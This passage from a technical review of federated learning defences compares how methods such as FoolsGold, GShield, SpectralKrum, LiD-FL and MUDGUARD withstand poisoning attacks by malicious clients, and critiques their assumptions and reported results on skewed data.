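| MNIST | 98.6 / 97.3 | 96.2 / 92.9 | 9.7 / 9.6 | 26.2 / 27.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.0 / 85.9 | 87.9 / 84.3 | 10.0 / 9.8 | 23.6 / 46.6 |
| GTSRB | 99.9 / 99.2 | 97.8 / 87.3 | 97.8 / 86.7 | 3.3 / 0.3 |

The seed dataset was 0.01% of the full dataset, which is six or seven images for MNIST and about five for GTSRB, which has 43 classes. FLTrust and LFR were given equally few images, though FLTrust's default is 100, so their poor results are weak evidence of how they would do with a normal root dataset. The LFR in this comparison also evaluated each update separately instead of leaving clients out one at a time. Even so, it practically matched FedGuard on GTSRB.

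FedGuard's accuracy on skewed data is hard to reconcile with the described set-up. In a smaller MNIST test, Jiang and colleagues used one honest client and seven attackers, again with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.01, which would typically give the honest client only a few of the ten digits. The server accepted no malicious model in any of the ten rounds, so the model learned only from this client and the seed images. Yet it classified 84.8% of the test images correctly, which requires recognising at least eight or nine digits well. The actual skew was probably much milder than the stated parameter implies, at least for the honest client. Jiang and colleagues give no convergence theorem to support the results independently.

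### Could an attacker pass FedGuard's test and still do harm?

FedGuard checks a model's answers on a handful of seed images that every client knows in advance. A malicious client could train on those images as instructed and on harmful data otherwise. A neural network can easily memorise seven images while learning wrong labels for thousands of others, so its confidence on the seed images is weak evidence that it behaves well elsewhere. A backdoor may pass the check even more easily, because it hardly affects clean inputs.

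Jiang and colleagues did not test an attacker who adapts to the defence in this way. Their label-flipping and backdoor attackers come closest, since they train a model and corrupt only half of their local data. FedGuard rejected all of them in the small test. But Jiang and colleagues do not make clear whether the corrupted half included copies of the seed images. If it did, these attackers were not trying to pass FedGuard's check.

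The other attacks are crude. The one named after "A Little Is Enough" adds random noise, which the original attack does not, and the one named after Krum only halves the model's parameters. The classifier also trains on imitations of known attacks, and the researchers report no test on a kind of attack absent from its training data.

Honest clients with unusual data can pass FedGuard's test because the answers do not depend on anyone's own data, but attackers can pass it for the same reason. Zeno makes it harder for attackers to prepare by drawing its test examples only after the updates arrive. FedGuard cannot keep its examples secret because clients have to train on them. It could add a second test on hidden examples, but an honest client with rare classes might fail it.

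## Can anomaly detection work without trusted data?

In an anomaly-based defence, the server looks for updates that seem unusual, then removes them or gives them less weight. Many of these defences need no root dataset or shared test examples, although some detectors that learn what is normal rely on samples from clients or on public data. The server cannot tell from the updates alone which of two groups of clients is honest, so each defence has to assume something about how attackers or honest clients behave. Some defences replace the honest-majority assumption with a different one, while others keep it in some form, either by assuming a limit on the number of attackers or by trusting the densest group.

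### Attackers who resemble one another

An attacker can, with little effort, join a federated system under many false identities, called sybils, and outnumber the honest clients. In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) propose a defence called FoolsGold, which identifies sybils by the similarity of their updates. Sybils share one goal, so their updates should resemble one another more than honest updates do, provided that honest clients hold different data.

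In their opening experiment, ten honest clients each held one MNIST digit, and the attackers held images of ones labelled as sevens. Under plain averaging, the model classified 35.9% of ones as sevens with one attacker and 96.2% with two. On skewed data, an honest majority of clients does not guarantee an honest majority for each class. Only two of the twelve clients were attackers, but only one honest client held any ones.

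FoolsGold computes each client's weight in five steps:

1. The server adds up all the updates that client i has sent so far, which gives a history Hᵢ.
2. It computes the cosine cᵢⱼ between every pair of histories and notes each client's highest value, vᵢ.
3. If client j has a higher maximum than client i, the server multiplies cᵢⱼ by vᵢ/vⱼ. This "pardoning" protects an honest client that happens to resemble a sybil.
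4. The client's score is αᵢ = 1 − maxⱼ cᵢⱼ. The server divides all scores by the largest one.
5. It replaces each score with κ · (ln(αᵢ/(1 − αᵢ)) + 0.5), cut off at 0 and 1, and uses the result as the client's weight.

The constant κ controls how sharply the last step separates clients. The experiments use κ = 1, which gives no weight to clients whose score after step 4 is below about 0.38 and full weight to those above about 0.62.

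FoolsGold does not assume an honest majority. On MNIST, it withstood 990 sybils with only ten honest clients, and it needs no estimate of the number of attackers. Fung and colleagues configured Multi-Krum with the exact number of sybils, but it still failed once they exceeded about a third of the clients. FoolsGold does require at least one honest client for every class. It performed worst against a lone attacker, because it detects attackers by the similarity of their updates to each other.

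### Honest clients that look like colluders

Two honest clients with the same few classes also resemble each other. Suppose three honest clients take part and nobody attacks. Two of them hold the same two digits, and their histories have a cosine of 0.9. The third holds other digits, and its history has a cosine of 0.1 with each of theirs. After step 4, the first two have scores of about 0.1 and the third has a score of 1. FoolsGold gives the first two no weight, so the model never learns their digits.

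If every client has an equally close double, the division in step 4 restores all the weights. But a single client without a close double can prevent this. Suppose 20 honest clients form ten such pairs, and a lone attacker sends updates unlike anyone else's. The attacker gets the highest score, so step 4 scales the other scores against it. All 20 honest clients then get zero weight, and only the attacker's updates change the model.

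Fung and colleagues recommend combining FoolsGold with a defence against a limited number of attackers, such as Multi-Krum. This brings back a limit on the attackers' share, and Multi-Krum also has trouble with skewed data. In their tests, it did especially badly on such data because it removed honest clients, whose updates varied more than the sybils' updates.

They also varied the data from one class per client to the same mixture of classes for every client. The attack succeeded on less than 1% of its targets in every combination. But the skewed part of each honest client's data came from a different class, so no two honest clients specialised in the same one. The attack rate also doesn't measure harm to honest clients. In one test on KDDCup99, a collection of network intrusion records, FoolsGold wrongly penalised an honest client for colluding with a lone attacker, and the model became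 worse at recognising that client's class.

An attacker who knows about FoolsGold can add noise that makes the sybils' updates look different but cancels out in the sum. Fung and colleagues describe this weakness themselves and offer an optional remedy, which compares clients only on the parameters that matter most to the model's predictions, where noise is harder to hide.

In *FedLAD*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025) apply a stricter test of redundancy. The server discards any client's model that is an exact linear combination of the others, on the grounds that it adds no information and may be malicious. They tested this with ten clients, 20% to 80% of which flipped labels, on data split with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. In the abstract they claim a low attack success rate over the whole range, but in their results the rate rises sharply on CIFAR-10 and on AG_NEWS, a collection of news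 articles, once attackers exceed 50% of clients.

A more basic problem is that ten models with millions of parameters, each trained on random batches, are practically never exact combinations of one another. The published algorithm has no tolerance for near matches, so it should keep all ten and give the same result as plain averaging. Any real advantage over other defences must come from something the description leaves out.

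### Attackers who are inconsistent over time

A server can also compare each client's updates with its own past updates, without using other clients. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) describes how a defence called FLDetector does this. An honest client trains on the same data in every round, so its updates satisfy certain consistency constraints that an attacker's made-up updates tend to violate.

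The constraint arises because a gradient computed on all of a client's data changes between rounds only when the model does. For a small change in the model, the gradient changes by roughly the curvature of the client's loss times the change in the model. Unusual data do not make a client less predictable in this sense. But a server that used one curvature estimate for all clients would probably predict worst for those with rare data. Small random batches also make honest updates less steady.

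*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* presents an attack that makes FLDetector ineffective by keeping malicious updates consistent across rounds. A client that trains normally on wrong labels produces consistent updates without deliberately adjusting them, because they follow from a fixed dataset, just like an honest client's.

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RECESS Vaccine for Federated Learning*, make the server test clients actively. In a test round, normal training stops. The server takes client i's last update gᵢ and builds a probe,

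pᵢ = gᵢ/‖gᵢ‖ + a little noise in a few parameters,

where a threshold limits how far the noise may turn the direction. The client receives the probe as if it were the combined update of all clients, trains from there, and sends a new update. The server then compares the new update with the probe, taking both direction and length into account.

An honest client's updates keep fitting the model to its own data, so its response should stay steady when the probe is altered slightly. Many attackers calculate their updates from the other clients' updates, to push the model as far from the honest result as possible, and Yan and colleagues expect these attackers' responses to change abruptly. The server compares each client's responses to produce a trust score that builds up over many rounds, and uses the scores to weight the clients' updates.

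RECESS judges each client by its own consistency instead of comparing it with the majority, which gives it the best approach to skewed data among these methods. A client with rare data differs from its peers but may still behave consistently. Yan and colleagues compared RECESS with FLTrust, DnC and five classic aggregation rules on four datasets, and report that it lost less accuracy under recent attacks than any of them.

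The test still cannot distinguish an honest client from one that trains steadily on wrong labels. Yan and colleagues also leave out an attack in which fake clients all pull the model towards one fixed, inaccurate model. They doubt that an attacker could inject enough fake clients in practice, and suggest that the server could replace the weighted average with the median or Krum if necessary. But both of these rely on an honest majority and tend to under-represent clients with rare data.

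Colluding clients may also recognise the test. In a normal round they all receive the same combined update, but in a test round each receives something close to its own previous update. They could then respond honestly in test rounds and attack in the others.

### Clean first rounds

*GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) assumes that no client attacks during the first few rounds. The server uses these rounds to learn what honest updates look like, then checks later updates against that pattern.

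In each clean round, GShield computes the cosines between the clients' updates, using only the last layer of the network. The k-means algorithm then splits the clients into two clusters. The server treats the larger, denser cluster as honest, averages its updates and records the mean and standard deviation of its similarity scores. At the end of the clean phase, it averages these figures over the rounds to get μ and σ. From then on, it accepts client i only if

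|simᵢ − μ|/σ ≤ z_α,

where simᵢ is the client's similarity score and z_α is a cut-off from the normal distribution.

Even with the clean rounds, GShield relies on the densest group to define what counts as normal. The paper does not explain exactly how the server calculates a client's score in later rounds. If the score is the average similarity to the other participants, it also depends on who else takes part, so in a round with mostly malicious clients, the attackers would resemble more of the participants than the honest clients would.

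GShield can exclude honest clients before any attack begins, because it always forms two clusters and drops one, much like the loss-based clustering of Kritharakis and colleagues. Sameera and colleagues describe the smaller cluster as outliers and low-quality updates, but an honest client with rare classes would look the same. The server then judges that client by a standard learned from the other cluster, which puts it at a further disadvantage. If μ is 0.8, σ is 0.05 and the cut-off is 1.96, the server accepts scores from about 0.70 to 0.90. It would reject about 5% of updates that follow the fitted distribution, but it would reject an honest client with a score of 0.3 every time.

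The experiments used 50 clients, half of whom took part in each round, and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. After the clean rounds, between 5% and 25% of clients flipped the labels of one class. The table gives the percentage of that class that the model still recognised in the runs with five clean rounds. It compares the method with Krum, the trimmed mean, the median and FLAME, another clustering defence. CIC-Darknet2020 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 are datasets of network traffic records.

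| Dataset | 5% attackers: best rival / GShield | 25% attackers: best rival / GShield |
|---|---|---|
| CIC-Darknet2020 | 36.2 / 79.5 | 0.2 / 76.8 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 86.3 / 91.1 | 59.9 / 83.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 95.6 / 95.9 | 88.8 / 92.3 |
| EMNIST | 97.0 / 99.2 | 87.3 / 97.9 |

GShield leads throughout, by a small margin on Fashion-MNIST and a large one on CIC-Darknet2020. The abstract's gain of 43% to 65% matches the first cell of the table, where the four rivals recognised between 14.6% and 36.2% of the class, although the paper's text attributes that gain to the other traffic dataset. With 10% attackers in the same setting, the median reached 79.9%. More attackers should not help a defence, so the low figures at 5% may be due in large part to chance. The lead at 25% is more convincing, because the rivals were already below 2% with 20% attackers.

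At least three quarters of the clients were honest in every test, so the results cannot show whether GShield works without an honest majority. The main tests measured only recognition of the attacked class and an overall F1 score, so they also do not show how many honest clients GShield excluded.

### Honest updates in a common subspace

*SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) uses the observation that a model tends to move in a limited number of directions as it learns. The server keeps the last 50 combined updates and uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which they varied most. An update that points largely outside the subspace formed by these directions is suspicious.

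Let U be a matrix whose columns are these directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others. The part of an update g that lies outside the subspace has length

ρ(g) = ‖g − UUᵀg‖.

The server calculates ρ for the stored updates and sets its threshold at the 98th percentile. It then projects each client's update onto the subspace and runs Krum on the projections, keeping the n − f − 2 updates with the best scores. It removes any of these whose ρ exceeds the threshold and averages the rest. If none remain, it keeps the one with the smallest ρ.

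SpectralKrum needs no trusted data, but it still assumes an honest majority, because Krum selects updates with close neighbours and requires the number of attackers, f, as an input. It also excludes honest clients by design. With ten participants, two of them attackers, Krum keeps six updates, so every round that uses this selection excludes at least two of the eight honest clients, a false exclusion rate of at least 25%, before SpectralKrum applies its threshold.

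The threshold is likely to exclude some honest clients with rare data. The server sets it using combined updates, in which differences between clients partly cancel out, but applies it to each client's update separately. Updates from honest clients with rare data have a larger component outside the common directions than combined updates do.

Tripathi and colleagues tested SpectralKrum against eight other rules on CIFAR-10, using more than 56,000 training rounds in total. They divided the data among 100 clients with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, and ten took part in each round. The "seven attack scenarios" in the abstract are six attacks and one case with no attack. Two of the attacks, adaptive steering and buffer drift, target this kind of defence. Adaptive steering hides most of the harmful update inside the subspace, while buffer drift slowly shifts the server's record of past updates.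 The table shows percentage accuracy with two attackers, averaged over all rounds. DnC-PMF is a variant of DnC.

| Attack | SpectralKrum | DnC-PMF | Multi-Krum | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 51.6 | 51.7 | 57.8 |
| Sign flipping | 49.7 | 50.9 | 50.9 | 52.1 |
| Adaptive steering | 49.7 | 51.1 | 51.0 | 39.6 |
| Buffer drift | 47.5 | 49.8 | 47.5 | 54.7 |
| Label flipping | 39.0 | 50.5 | 50.4 | 57.1 |
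| MinMax | 48.7 | 50.9 | 50.8 | 56.4 |
| Backdoor | 47.2 | 51.2 | 50.7 | 57.5 |

Tripathi and colleagues conclude that their method is competitive against sign flipping and the two attacks on the subspace, but has no consistent advantage against label flipping and MinMax. Updates from these last two attacks can lie inside the subspace, where ρ cannot distinguish them from honest updates.

Even the first part of this conclusion is too favourable to SpectralKrum. DnC-PMF does better in every row. SpectralKrum clearly beats the geometric median only under adaptive steering, and is 13 points behind it without an attack. SpectralKrum also does better under five of the six attacks than under none, which suggests that the rule itself causes much of its shortfall. An uninformative ρ also cannot explain why label flipping hurts SpectralKrum so much more than Multi-Krum, which does not use ρ.

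The default settings also raise doubt because they require the server to find 50 directions in 40 vectors, which can supply at most 40. The server stores 50 combined updates and discards the shortest tenth and the longest tenth before looking for directions. According to the paper, the server uses the ordinary median in such a case, but SpectralKrum's results differ from the median's, so the code presumably does something else.

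### Clusters around known honest clients

Clustering cannot show which cluster is honest. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identifies it using a few clients that the server knows to be honest. There must be at least two of these, and at most half of all honest clients. The method also doesn't fix the number of clusters in advance, because a forced split discards honest updates when nobody attacks.

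The server first reduces every update to two numbers, its position along the two directions in which the current updates vary most. It then sorts the distances between the k known honest clients from smallest to largest and uses the one at position ⌈r · k(k − 1)/2⌉ as its radius ε, with r = 0.2 in the experiments. With five known clients there are ten distances, so ε is the second smallest. The standard clustering algorithm DBSCAN then builds clusters from points that have enough neighbours (five in these experiments) within ε, and labels isolated points as noise.

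If the two clients that determined ε share a cluster, the server treats that cluster as honest. If both are noise, it normally chooses the nearest cluster. It then removes every member farther than 3ε from all known honest clients, so that attackers cannot form a chain leading away from the honest updates. A small neural network places artificial points around the edge of the cluster, and the server clusters again. These points can connect outlying honest clients to the cluster, but the server excludes them from the final average.

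EnCAgg does not need an honest majority, but it does need trusted clients. The researchers tested it with up to 10% or 60% malicious clients. Each cell gives the accuracy under UA-FedRec (originally an attack on news recommendation), ALIE and MinMax.

| Dataset and attackers | EnCAgg | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10% | 98.6 / 98.2 / 98.2 | 98.1 / 97.2 / 97.3 |
| MNIST, 60% | 98.3 / 97.9 / 97.8 | 97.5 / 91.8 / 89.9 |
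| CIFAR-10, 10% | 81.9 / 81.0 / 80.6 | 80.1 / 56.5 / 53.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 81.5 / 80.7 / 80.4 | 79.4 / 20.2 / 19.0 |

EnCAgg loses little accuracy when there is no attack, reaching 81.6% on CIFAR-10. An adaptive attack exploits EnCAgg's reduction of each update to two numbers by keeping malicious updates close to honest ones in those two directions while changing them in others. Under this attack, EnCAgg still reached 97.5% accuracy with 10% malicious clients and 94.7% with 60%. No rival exceeded 76.1% with 60% malicious clients.

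The 60% figure is a maximum, because each malicious client decided separately in every round whether to attack or send an honest update. The paper does not state how often they attacked. If 12 of 20 clients were malicious and each attacked half the time, attackers would outnumber honest participants in about 0.3% of rounds.

Zhang and colleagues also do not describe how they divided the data among clients, so it is hard to tell from the results how well EnCAgg handles skew. It has an obvious weakness under strong skew because it keeps only one cluster of updates, and honest updates may form ten if each honest client holds one class. It would also choose a small radius if two of the known clients had similar data, and so exclude honest clients that differ from them. The artificial points are meant to prevent this, but in a test on news recommendation, removing these points lowered performance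 by only about 0.1 percentage points. They may matter more on heavily skewed data, which the paper does not test separately.

### Detectors that learn what is normal

A server can train a model to recognise normal updates instead of relying on a measure of abnormality chosen by hand. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning via Credibility Assessment on Non-IID Data* (Zhai, Ren and colleagues, 2021) uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on normal updates should reconstruct unusual updates badly.

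Their method, BRCA, applies the autoencoder to the last convolutional layer of each client's model. If mᵢ is the reconstruction error for client i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the errors in that round, the detection score is

eᵢ = exp(−2(mᵢ − μ)/σ).

The server computes a second score with the same formula, using the loss of the client's model on a sample of that client's own data. Each client shares this sample with the server before training. The server combines the two scores, gives zero weight to clients with below-average combined scores and weights the others by their scores.

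The threshold can discard most clients even when all of them are honest. Suppose that five honest clients have reconstruction errors of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If σ is the standard deviation, their detection scores are about 16.9, 4.1, 1, 0.2 and 0.1, with an average of 4.5. On this score alone, the server would keep one client and discard four. If σ is the variance, as the paper says, the server would keep two. The exponential makes the best score so large that it raises the average above most of the other scores. On skewed data, the discarded clients would tend to be those with the least typical models.

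Zhai and colleagues tested BRCA on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, two of them Byzantine, and gave the honest clients between one and ten classes. They compared it with Krum and with Abnormal, an earlier autoencoder detector that learns from the test dataset and does not adapt during training. In the table, the attackers set every parameter to the same number. The last column shows how much accuracy BRCA gains when the server also trains the combined model on the shared samples.

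| Classes per client | Krum | Abnormal | BRCA | Gain from server training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69.6 | 69.0 | 71.3 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 39.8 | 64.4 | 69.1 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 20.7 | 48.3 | 61.9 | 13.6 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 17.8 | 52.9 | 35.1 |

Abnormal handles moderate skew much better than Krum but fails when each client has only one class. BRCA still reaches 52.9% in that case, but its new detector may not have contributed to this result. Subtracting the server-training gain from BRCA's accuracy gives exactly Abnormal's accuracy in all four rows, and the same is true under the paper's other two attacks, Gaussian noise and sign flipping. Either the new detector made no difference to accuracy, or Zhai and colleagues calculated the gain by comparing BRCA with Abnormal instead of with BRCA without server training.

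BRCA also depends on data the server must trust. Zhai and colleagues first trained the CIFAR-10 detector with pictures from other classes, and the server uses samples shared by clients both to compute the second score and for its own training. As in DiverseFL, a malicious client can share a sample that suits its attack. In *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, Raza, Li and colleagues (2022) train a one-class support vector machine, which learns the boundary around normal examples, to detect malicious updates in heart-signal classification and activity recognition. Their method relies on a reference model built from a public dataset, so honest patients with unusual heart signals could look abnormal if that dataset contains nobody like them.

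## Can the server keep several models instead of deciding who is honest?

A server that must end each round with a single model has to decide which clients to trust. If it keeps several models, it can postpone that decision. It then needs only a guarantee that at least one of the models is good, which is possible even when most clients are malicious.

### Why a list escapes the one-half limit

The approach, called list-decodable learning, comes from robust statistics, the study of estimation from partly corrupted data. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, credit the idea to 2008 work on clustering by Balcan and colleagues. The name is an analogy with coding theory, where a decoder can return a short list of possible originals for a badly garbled message. The algorithm returns at most m answers and guarantees that at least one is within a set error of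 the truth.

If four updates lie near A and six near B, the server cannot safely choose between them, but it can return both, and one will be right whichever group is honest. If it knows that at least four of the ten clients are honest, two answers are enough, because ten updates can form at most two separate groups of four or more. In general, if a share h of the clients is honest, the updates can form at most 1/h separate groups of at least that size. Attackers can create false groups, but each one needs as many clients as there are honest ones.

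Attackers can also send updates close to the honest ones, but these bias the answer only slightly. Updates that would bias it more are different enough to form a separate group. Charikar and colleagues prove that, when the honest fraction h is at most one half, some answer on the list lies within about σ/√h of the honest average, ignoring constants and logarithms, where σ bounds the spread of the honest points in any direction. This bound is about 1.6σ if 40% of the points are honest and 5σ if only 4% are.

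A longer list can reduce this error, but the list grows very quickly as the error shrinks. In *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025) studied honest points from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. They show that an error of ε requires a list of about exp(C · log²(1/h)/ε²) answers, where C is a constant. The length does not depend on the number of dimensions, which helps with models that have millions of parameters. But for h = 0.25 and ε = 0.01, an example from their introduction, the list would have more than 10^8,000 answers if C were 1, so a server that wants a short list has to accept a sizeable error.

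### How LiD-FL keeps its list

Liu, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *LiD-FL*, brought list-decodable learning to federated learning. Their server has no data of its own. It keeps q models and repeats five steps:

1. The server picks one of its models and one client, both at random, and sends the model to the client.
2. The client trains the model on its own data and returns its update. A Byzantine client may return anything.
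3. The server adds the update to the model and puts the result on the list as a new entry, alongside the old version.
4. The server sends the list of q + 1 models to all clients. Each honest client votes for the model with the lowest loss on its own validation data, while Byzantine clients vote as they like.
5. The server deletes the model with the fewest votes.

The server must know a lower limit on the honest share h, because its list must hold at least 1/h models, rounded down. Suppose four of ten clients are honest, so the list length q is 2 and each vote has three candidates. If the honest clients agree on the best model, it gets four votes. To push it into last place, the attackers would have to give each of the other two models at least four votes, or eight in total, and they have only six. With a list of one, there would be two candidates and the attackers would win by six votes to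 four.

The server must keep five models if 20% of the clients are honest, and ten if 10% are. If more than half are honest, one model is enough and the method becomes an ordinary majority vote.

### The convergence theorem

The theorem assumes that the loss f is smooth and strongly convex, with lowest curvature μ and highest curvature L, and that the noise in each client's gradient has a variance of at most σ². All clients' data must follow one distribution. Honest clients must also estimate the loss of any model to within η, with high probability. If w_T is the best model on the list after T rounds, then, up to a factor close to 1 in the last term,

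E[f(w_T) − f(w*)] ≤ exp(−μh(1 − δ)T/(Lq)) · E[f(w₀) − f(w*)] + q(4ηL + σ²)/(2μh)

with probability at least 1 − δT, where δ bounds the chance that a vote fails.

Progress depends on h/q because the server is sure to make progress only in rounds when it draws both the best model and an honest client. This happens in one round out of five with 60% malicious clients and two models, and in one out of 25 with 80% malicious clients and five models. The permanent error, the last term in the bound, is five times larger in the second case.

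The proof omits a square in its bound on failed votes, so the theorem needs more clients than stated. For 1,500 rounds with 60% malicious clients and a 95% chance of success, the stated formula requires about 80 clients and the corrected one about 460, even if honest clients almost never misjudge a model. The argument for the method still holds, but the guarantee does not cover the experiments, which used 35 clients.

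### Experiments with a malicious majority

Liu, Shan and colleagues tested LiD-FL on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10. They gave all clients similar data, which removed FEMNIST's natural skew. The attackers used label flipping, sign flipping, random noise, ALIE, inner product manipulation or an "omniscient" attack that steers the plain average to a chosen value. The attackers also voted for the worst model on the list. The researchers compared LiD-FL with plain averaging, the median, the geometric median and a rule that limits the length of updates.

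The table gives accuracy in per cent for logistic regression on FEMNIST, the experiment closest to the theorem's assumptions. LiD-FL's accuracy was lowest under random noise at all three shares of attackers.

| Malicious clients | LiD-FL, worst attack | Best rival, worst attack | Plain average, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 57 | 24 | 63 |
| 60% | 55 | 2 | 62 |
| 80% | 49 | 1 | 57 |

LiD-FL loses little accuracy even when four out of five clients are malicious. Under random noise, it is six to eight points less accurate than the plain average, because averaging cancels out much of the noise, while LiD-FL uses one client's update per round. A variant averages groups of neighbouring updates and picks one of these averages at random. With 60% malicious clients, this raised the worst result from 55% to 58%.

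With neural networks and 60% malicious clients, LiD-FL reached 71% to 73% on FEMNIST and 50% to 53% on CIFAR-10. The paper's neural-network results for 80% malicious clients are less reliable, because most of them are identical to those for 60%, including the standard deviations.

All the competing methods either rely on an honest majority or have no defence when there isn't one, so their collapse was predictable. A comparison with FLTrust or another reference-based defence would have been more informative. The tests also don't include a backdoor attack, which could be a serious problem for this method. A backdoored model can have a low loss on clean data, so honest clients might vote for it.

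### One model for each group

The server can also sort clients into groups and train a separate model for each. *Robust Federated Learning in a Heterogeneous Environment* (2019) proposes this for clients with different kinds of data and uses a Byzantine-tolerant training method inside each group. *Byzantine-Robust Clustered Federated Learning* (Tao, Yang and Kulkarni, 2023) alternates between estimating each client's group and improving each group's model, using the trimmed mean or the median within the group.

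These rules need an honest majority in every group, which is harder to achieve than an honest majority overall. Suppose 90 honest clients form ten groups of nine, and ten attackers all join the same group. The attackers make up a tenth of all clients but outnumber the honest members of that group.

*MUDGUARD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) relies on the grouping itself to keep attackers away from honest clients. It allows a majority of clients to be malicious, as well as fewer than half of the servers if there are at least three. Malicious clients and servers may collude. The other parties follow the protocol but may try to learn about one another's data.

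Each client adds noise to its update, partly removes the noise, and keeps only the sign of each parameter's change. It then splits these signs into secret shares, one for each server, so that no minority of servers can reconstruct them. The servers use the shares to calculate how similar each pair of updates is. Two updates that agree on 70% of their signs have a similarity of 0.4, and two that agree on half have a similarity of 0.

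Each client now has a row of similarity scores, one for every client. DBSCAN, which EnCAgg also uses, groups clients whose rows are close together. The servers combine the updates within each group and return the result only to its members, who can use a cryptographic hash to check whether a server has tampered with it. The servers never have to judge which group is honest, whereas FLAME discards the smaller cluster as malicious.

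Wang and colleagues prove that attackers will not share a group with honest clients if the distance allowed within a group is below √2. But they model malicious updates as random, unrelated signs. Each such update has a similarity of 1 with itself and 0 with any other, so the rows for two of them in the similarity matrix differ in two entries and lie √2 apart. The proof does not cover attackers who imitate honest updates.

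The experiments used 100 clients, 60% of them malicious by default. True positive and true negative rates for the grouping were above 91% for six of the seven attacks, including an adaptive backdoor attack that kept malicious updates close to honest ones. They were 83–88% for the edge-case attack, which puts wrong labels on unusual inputs, such as sevens from old Swedish church records labelled as ones. This attack succeeded on up to 9.3% of its targets, compared with at most 2.5% for ordinary backdoors.

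Wang and colleagues left out ALIE because it requires knowing the honest updates, which their system keeps secret. This is a weak reason, since attackers who control 60 clients can estimate the average and spread of honest updates from those clients' own clean data. The paper's adaptive attacker already trains on clean data to imitate an honest update.

Protecting against malicious servers requires the servers to exchange a lot of data. For a network with about two million parameters, they exchanged around 5 GB per round even after optimisation.

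### Who picks the model?

When LiD-FL training ends, each client tests the models on the final list with its own data and chooses which to use. In MUDGUARD, each client receives only its own group's result, so it has no choice to make. Both arrangements can serve honest clients that took part, but a company may want to release a single model to people who did not. It cannot choose that model by votes or group size, because the attackers may have more votes and a larger group. Liu, Shan and colleagues report the accuracy of the best model on LiD-FL's final list, which they identified by averaging test results over all clients. A real server could not trust that average, because malicious clients can report false results.

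The server can use a small amount of trusted data to choose among the models. Charikar and colleagues call this setting the semi-verified model and estimate that the number of trusted examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of models. If one of five models answers half of all questions correctly and the others almost none, 20 clean examples are normally enough to identify it. If two models have accuracies of 55% and 50%, the server may need several hundred examples to choose between them.

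Trusted data can therefore replace a very long list of models. Charikar and colleagues show that a server without trusted data can use such a list instead. Suppose a method needs k trusted examples, and 40% of the data available to the server is honest. The server can draw k examples at random, run the method as if they were trusted, and repeat this about 2.5^k times to get one entirely honest draw. Each run produces a model, so for 100 examples, the default size of FLTrust's root dataset, the list would contain about 10^40 models.

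A server that has trusted data may not need to keep a list of models. Zhao and Wan (2023), in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, argue that producing a list first is complicated and wastes samples. They propose combining a small clean dataset directly with the clients' updates.

The list still has an advantage, because the server needs trusted data only once, after training, to compare a few finished models. But like a root dataset, this data must represent the honest clients.

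### When skew divides the honest clients

LiD-FL's vote protects the best model only if honest clients agree on which model is best. Suppose two of its four honest clients hold mostly pictures of cats and the other two hold mostly pictures of lorries. The candidates are a general model, a cat model and a lorry model. Each honest client votes for its own specialist, so the general model gets no honest votes and can be dropped, even if it is the best on their combined data. In a later round, the attackers add a harmful model and give it five votes and the cat model one. The lorry model comes last with two votes and is dropped, so half of the honest clients lose the model that suited them.

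The server could keep enough models to have one for each kind of honest client. Charikar and colleagues make this possible in principle by treating one group's data as real and everything else, including other honest data, as fake. But the honest share, h, then counts only a single group. If 40 of 100 clients are honest and form ten groups of four, h falls from 0.4 to 0.04. LiD-FL would have to keep 25 models, and a group's model would be sure to progress only when the server drew both that model and one of the group's four clients. That would happen on average once in 625 rounds, or two or three times in the 1,500 rounds of the FEMNIST experiments.

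Liu, Shan and colleagues leave skewed data to future work, but Wang and colleagues tested MUDGUARD with several values of the group probability q, where 0.1 means no skew. The table compares accuracy (in %) under plain averaging among the honest clients alone with accuracy under the worst of four untargeted attacks when 60% of clients were malicious.

| Group probability | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
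|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.6 → 97.5 | 78.7 → 77.2 | 57.3 → 55.4 |
| 0.5 | 97.7 → 95.2 | 78.3 → 75.7 | 56.2 → 53.4 |
| 0.7 | 89.8 → 87.2 | 65.0 → 63.7 | 42.6 → 39.4 |
| 0.9 | 70.9 → 68.2 | 56.6 → 54.2 | 22.9 → 21.6 |

MUDGUARD's accuracy stays within about three percentage points of the attack-free result at every level of skew, so the attacks do little damage. But the attack-free result is poor under strong skew, falling to 70.9% on MNIST, whereas plain averaging reached 98.8% in one of Karimireddy and colleagues' tests on skewed data. A better training method might have given a much higher attack-free result.

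The near match on MNIST suggests that most honest clients stayed together, because a group trained mainly on one digit would probably do far worse on the full test set. Wang and colleagues do not report how many groups the honest clients formed, and they give grouping rates only for a group probability of 0.5.

The method of Wang and colleagues can isolate honest clients. If an honest client's signs agree with everyone else's only half the time, its row is at least √2 away from every other row, by the same calculation as for random attackers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that DBSCAN may label such a client as noise. They also say that attackers who send random updates receive a combined update made of noise. If the system combines the updates of all isolated clients in this way, an honest client with rare data could end up training with the attackers.

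Even a group without attackers may have too little data. When Wang and colleagues reduced the number of honest clients from 50 to ten, accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an attack fell from 57.3% to 48.9%, even though those ten clients together still trained on all ten classes. A group of four clients that hold mostly one class would have even less to learn from.

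## Which defences hold up best when tested on the same skewed data?

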